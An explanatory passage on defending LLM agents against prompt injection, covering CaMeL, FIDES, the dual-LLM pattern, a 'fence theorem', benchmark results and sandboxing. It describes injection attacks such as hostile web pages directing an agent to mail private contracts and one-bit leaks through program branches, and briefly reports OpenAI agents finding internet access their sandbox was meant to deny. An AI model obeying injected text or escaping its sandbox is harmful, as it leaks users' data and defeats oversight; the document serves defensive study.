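In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues suggest that, because no current defence stops every attack, designers "may design systems with the assumption that prompt injection attacks are possible" if a model reads untrusted sources. Their examples include using several models with different permissions, or letting a model reach untrusted data only through well-defined interfaces.

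### Three principles from 1975

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of principles for protecting information in computers. Three of them show what is wrong with the basic agent loop.

| Principle | What it requires | What the basic loop does |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A program has only the permissions its job needs | Alice's errand needs one message, one file, one web page and one reply, but her assistant can use all her mail and files |
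| Complete mediation | Something checks every access against the rules | The harness handles every call but checks only its form, and nothing checks the text that comes back |
| Fail-safe defaults | The system refuses anything that nobody has permitted | The harness runs any well-formed call |

Complete mediation is the easiest requirement to add because the agent's calls already pass through the harness. Dongol notes that AgentDojo's harness achieves it by checking every call and fetch before executing it, and that an agent with an unsupervised browser lacks it.

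The other two principles require working out what a task needs. The model can do this well, but its answer is unreliable once it has read untrusted text. Several designs therefore have the model decide what the task needs before it reads any such text.

### Planning before reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs that limit what untrusted text can do. In one of them, plan-then-execute, the model fixes its list of tool calls in advance. If a user asks the agent to email today's schedule to his boss, John Doe, the plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John Doe. An injection in a calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but it can replace the email's text with anything.

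In the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, and the privileged model refers to them only by name. For example, the privileged model can request an email to the address in a variable, and the software fills in the address when it calls the email tool. An injection can still hijack the quarantined model, but it cannot reach the model that chooses the actions.

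| Pattern | How it limits untrusted text | What the text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in a result |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its calls before reading | The contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | The answer about that document |
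| Dual LLM | Only a model without tools reads the text | That model's answers |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a whole program before reading | The values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request once it has served its purpose | Whatever happens before the deletion |

Map-reduce suits tasks such as collecting this month's invoices for the accounts department. A separate model instance checks whether each file is an invoice, and a second stage emails the matches. A malicious file can at most get itself included, which an attacker could also do by sending a real invoice. Context minimisation protects against hostile users. If a customer asks for a car quote and adds an injection to get a large discount, the software turns the request into a database search, then deletes the customer's words from the model's context before the model writes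 its answer.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable security guarantees as long as they depend on current language models. They propose design patterns that stop agents from doing some tasks in order to make others safe.

Separating the two models does not always protect private data. In one of Dongol's examples, the quarantined model can read both the user's notes and the attacker's text. An injection can make it quote the notes in its answer, which the plan then sends to the attacker. The privileged model never reads the injection, but it cannot inspect the variable that holds the answer either. A safer system also has to record where each value came from.

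### CaMeL and Alice's errand

CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines code-then-execute with such a record. It uses a trusted model that sees Alice's request but none of her mail, and has it write a program in a restricted form of Python. For the workshop errand, a simplified program could look like this:

```
mail  = read_mail(sender="Bob")
plan  = read_file("workshop plan")
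site  = ask("Find the venue's web address", plan)
page  = fetch(site)
reply = ask("Answer the questions in this mail",
            mail.text, plan, page)
send_mail(mail.sender, reply)
```

Each "ask" sends a question and some text to the quarantined model. The trusted model has not seen Bob's question about parking, so its program fetches the venue's page in case the answer is there.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It tags every value with its sources and with who may see it, and a value computed from several others inherits all their tags. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags of the arguments. A sensible policy for Alice could treat the values as follows:

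| Value | Source | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| mail.sender | The mail server's record | Recipient of a reply |
| site | Alice's own file | Address to fetch |
| page | The venue's web editor | Material for the text of a message |
| reply | Bob, Alice's file and the web editor | Text of a message to someone who may see the file |

Suppose the venue's page contains an instruction to mail Alice's contracts to a stranger, and the quarantined model follows it. The model can only return text, the program has no line that opens the contracts, and the recipient's address comes from the mail server. Bob may therefore get an odd message, but the program sends nothing to the stranger.

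*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which discusses using CaMeL in companies, notes that the system treats the model as a black box and does not have to recognise an attack. This should help against new kinds of injection. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because features such as exceptions make it hard to analyse a program in advance and guarantee where its data can go. It suggests a small language built for security, with simple conditions and loops that always end.

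The tags can also miss information that leaks through the program's decisions. Dongol describes a program that asks the quarantined model a question and sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are harmless constants, so the calls pass the check. But if an injection makes the answer depend on Alice's notes, the attacker learns one bit about them. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags values with the conditions that led to them, which should close this channel. Dongol has not analysed that mode, and notes that CaMeL's designers argue for its security without a formal proof.

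A cruder policy is easier to prove secure. Dongol shows that an agent with two models leaks nothing if the monitor refuses every outgoing message that contains private data and the attacker cannot see the refusals. This holds however the quarantined model behaves. But that monitor would also refuse Alice's reply, because the starting time in it comes from her file. A useful policy has to specify that Bob may see the workshop plan.

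### Labels for readers and writers

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which also keeps such a record but lets its planner choose one call at a time. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both systems as versions of the dual-LLM pattern.

In its fuller form, a FIDES label gives the people who may read a piece of data (R) and the people who could have written it (W). For data made from two pieces x and y,

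R(xy) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

W(xy) = W(x) ∪ W(y)

When an assistant combines two pieces of data, only people allowed to read both may read the result, and anyone who wrote either piece has influenced it. Suppose Alice and Bob may read Bob's message, and Alice, Bob and Carol may read the workshop plan. Alice and Bob may read a reply based on both, so the assistant can send it to Bob. If the reply included text from contracts that only Alice may read, she would be the only permitted reader and the policy would block the message.

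One FIDES policy allows a consequential call only if untrusted text did not influence the decision to make it. Another requires that everyone who receives the data has permission to read it. Costa and colleagues point out that the second policy does not stop an injection but limits the damage by blocking forbidden disclosures.

To keep the planner's context trusted, FIDES replaces any less trusted part of a tool's output with a variable. The planner might see when a message arrived but not its text. It can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. If the planner opens the variable, which it is allowed to do, its context counts as untrusted and the policy blocks consequential calls from then on.

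### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent without policies and never against FIDES with its policies. A much simpler defence, in which the model chose the tools it needed at the start and lost access to the rest, reduced the number to 20.

The finding of zero successful attacks is partly due to the test setup. The researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, which a company could not know in advance. They also excluded attacks that changed only the text of an answer, and cases where AgentDojo counted a blocked call as a successful attack. The result is good evidence that the policies work when the labels are correct, but it does not show that a company would label its data correctly.

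The protection came at a considerable cost in completed tasks, even without an attack:

| Agent, with GPT-4o | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

FIDES completed more tasks than an ordinary agent with the policies, but still far fewer than an unprotected one. Some of this gap arose because GPT-4o confused variable names and opened data it didn't need. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over an ordinary agent with policies rose from 8 to 16 percentage points. Newer models may reduce this part of the gap further.

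Hiding data can also make a model guess. In one banking task, the user wanted a new password if a recent transaction looked suspicious. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions, so the model judged one transaction suspicious by its amount and changed the password. This broke no policy, and AgentDojo counted the task as completed.

### Tasks whose plan depends on the data

Other failures come from the tasks themselves. Let S(d) be the set of all sequences of actions that solve a task when the available data are d. Costa and colleagues call the task data independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

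∩ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d

Forwarding the three newest emails to a colleague is data independent, because the assistant makes the same calls whatever the emails contain. Adding a calendar event only if one of them requests a meeting is data dependent. Alice's errand is data independent as long as the plan and the venue's page contain the answers. If Bob asked about hotels instead, the assistant might need a website that nobody could have named in advance.

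About 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks are data dependent, compared with 43.8% of its banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks. FIDES has a partial solution for them. In the calendar example, the quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no when asked whether they contain a meeting request. The planner reads the answer and, if it is yes, has the quarantined model extract the details into a variable for the calendar tool. An injection could create a false event but could not make the planner send a file.

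A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little for an instruction. But m such answers can lead a program down any of 2^m paths, much as the website got Claude to spell out personal details through the links Claude chose. The danger depends on what the branches do, so a designer should keep harmful actions out of all of them. Costa and colleagues did not include restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks did not need them.

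Restricted answers do not help when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. Many banking tasks require this, and FIDES blocks most of the resulting payments and account changes. It would treat a coding agent the same way if the user told it to follow a README. Blocking these actions is correct under the policy, but it prevents the agent from completing the task.

Kim and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off. Attackers can redirect an agent more easily when the model decides the order of its actions than when a developer has fixed that order. But people use agents partly to avoid specifying the steps in advance.

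### Where to put a fence

Another approach lets the model read untrusted text but takes away its dangerous tools. Dongol calls this a fence. If T is the set of tools the agent may use and F is the set of tools an injection could call, the monitor changes T at the first untrusted read:

T after the read = T before the read, without F

From then on, the monitor refuses any call to a tool in F.

By the fence theorem, this makes every plan relatively secure, meaning that an injection reveals only what the plan could have revealed without it. The monitor must never give the tools back. The theorem holds for any text the attacker writes, provided that each injection contains a request for a single call. It also assumes that neither secrets nor the monitor's answers affect when the model obeys an injection, and that the attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing.

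The proof relies on the order of events. An injection cannot affect the model until the model reads it, and by then the monitor has withdrawn the tools. The monitor blocks the injected call with no visible effect, and the plan continues. The attacker therefore sees the same messages as they would from an agent that never follows injected instructions.

Dongol uses three small agents to show why the timing of the fence matters. Each agent can send messages until its plan locks the Send tool.

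| Agent | Order of steps | What an injected message can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | Read email, read secret, lock | The secret |
| Middle Fence | Read email, lock, read secret | Private data already in memory |
| Early Fence | Lock, then read email | Nothing |

Middle Fence can leak private data even though it locks the tool before the agent reads the secret. The agent may already have private data in its memory from an earlier session, and the model can send that data between reading the email and locking the tool.

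Alice's assistant reads Bob's message in its first step, so a fence would reduce its usefulness as much as removing the tools for sending mail and fetching pages. This does not count as a loss under the theorem, because the imaginary agent used for comparison has the same fence.

An agent that answers a series of emails needs its tools restored between them. If the monitor restores the Send tool while an old email is still in the context, an injection in that email can make the agent use it. Dongol shows that a fence can safely restore tools at the start of a new session, but only if the software has cleared everything the model retained from untrusted text. The effect of a message limit also depends on timing. If an agent may send only one message and does so before reading untrusted text, an injection can't make it send another. If the agent reads the text first, an injection can make it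 use its one message to send a secret, and the user's own message is never sent.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem, like relative security itself, covers only leaks. It also leaves out multi-agent systems, poisoned tool descriptions, and tools whose replies depend on the agent's request, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

The theorem also does not cover agents whose model chooses every call, such as Alice's original assistant. A fence could still stop that assistant from sending mail after it reads a hostile page, but the theorem would not guarantee that nothing leaks.

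Real products can also violate the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that showing an answer to the user has no effect an attacker can see. EchoLeak broke this assumption because displaying the answer made the browser request an image. The theorem also assumes that attackers cannot write to trusted sources, so a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers does not count as trusted. Finally, it assumes that each session starts fresh, which is not true of an agent that retrieves memories from earlier sessions.

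Proofs of this kind also take a lot of work. Dongol's needed about 31,600 lines for 25 small agents and the theory behind them. Vassilev and colleagues say high costs have largely confined formal verification to applications where regulations require it. AI may reduce this work, since Claude Code helped generate Dongol's proofs and the proof checker verified every one. But somebody still has to make sure the real harness behaves like the one in the proof.

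### Permitted calls with false contents

Untrusted text can still corrupt an agent's output even when it is kept away from the plan. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. An injection in one email makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, so the agent makes the right calls in the right order but sends a useless message. A stricter policy could require that the message contain nothing untrusted, but the agent could then never send a summary of a stranger's email.

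The CaMeL program for Alice has a similar weakness. Its last "ask" gives the quarantined model Bob's message, Alice's plan and the venue's page in one query, so an injection on the page could change the starting time as well as the parking information. A safer program would use one query to get the starting time from the plan and another to get the parking information from the page, then join the answers. An injection could then falsify only the parking information, which the page's editor could have falsified without one.

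If an agent takes the amount and account number for a payment from an invoice, a false value can send money to a thief even when the agent makes exactly the payment call the user planned. A security policy can require the account to belong to a known supplier or the amount to match an order. A company can write these checks only if it has trusted data to compare with the invoice.

### Where the policy comes from

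All these designs depend on someone deciding what to allow. Cardei and colleagues show how much this matters with CoDA, a defence for diffusion language models. These models refine a whole output over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. At each step, CoDA finds the parts that a policy governs, such as the tool's name or the recipient. It then replaces the model's predicted probabilities p with the closest permitted ones:

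new probabilities = the permitted q for which D(q ‖ p) is smallest

D measures how far q is from p. Parts of the output that the policy does not restrict keep the model's original probabilities.

In one example, a user asks the agent to let Alice view a report. The agent's context also contains an injected instruction to create a public link and give an outsider editing rights. The policy permits only viewing rights for Alice, so CoDA steers the call back to the user's request without having to recognise the injection.

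When Cardei and colleagues supplied the correct policy for each task, no attack succeeded. They also had language models choose policies from the user's request. The model sees only trusted text when it chooses, so an attacker cannot influence the choice through a web page, but the model can still misunderstand the request. Some adaptive attacks succeeded when the policies were inaccurate, so the remaining risk lies largely in choosing the policy.

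### What a sandbox adds

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses software can reach. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider sandboxing good practice for every agent, whichever design pattern it uses.

Sandboxes are especially useful for agents that run code. A policy may allow a command to install a package without any check on what the package's scripts will do. If the sandbox contains no passwords and has no network connection, a malicious script has little to steal and no way to send it out. Many installations need the network, however, so a developer may have to permit certain addresses, and a malicious script could use any of them to send data out.

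A sandbox cannot check whether a permitted action serves the user. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that if the sandbox allows email, an injection can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message because it checks where the contents came from. The two defences work well together because CaMeL checks individual calls and the sandbox limits what happens after a call starts.

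Dongol's proofs give another reason to combine them. If an injection can run a short program instead of making a single call, a fence may stop the program from sending anything, but the program can still overwrite a variable that the plan sends later. A sandbox that discards the program's changes prevents this.

A sandbox also has to work as its designers intended. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were not supposed to have internet access, but they found a way to get it.

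### Products and official advice

The products described earlier use parts of these designs. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode enforces fixed limits on external communication. Claude's web_fetch tool checks where an address came from before opening it, much as CaMeL's policies check the source of an argument. The alphabet website bypassed that check, so even a fixed rule needs a careful definition of what counts as trusted.

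In Claude Code and Codex, the model still chooses each call as it works. Classifiers, approval and sandboxes can reduce the risk, but these agents lack the fixed plan that CaMeL and the fence theorem require. FIDES's results suggest one reason for companies to hesitate, since customers would notice if an assistant completed 50% of their tasks instead of 84%.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an open-source harness in which the model only proposes actions and the surrounding application authorises them. The harness applies permission rules, requests confirmation and keeps records that let a developer reconstruct what happened. Jin and colleagues say it offers no formal safety guarantees. It makes mediation and permissions explicit, but doesn't ensure that the permissions are right.

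Official advice favours limiting the system over trusting the model, but doesn't require a particular design. The NCSC tells designers to treat the model as a confusable deputy and restrict what it can do. NIST's advice is voluntary, and its taxonomy doesn't specify how much risk an organisation should accept. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a defence also try to break it, and measure its security and drawbacks together. A company could follow all this advice and still give an agent broad permissions if it was willing to accept the risk.
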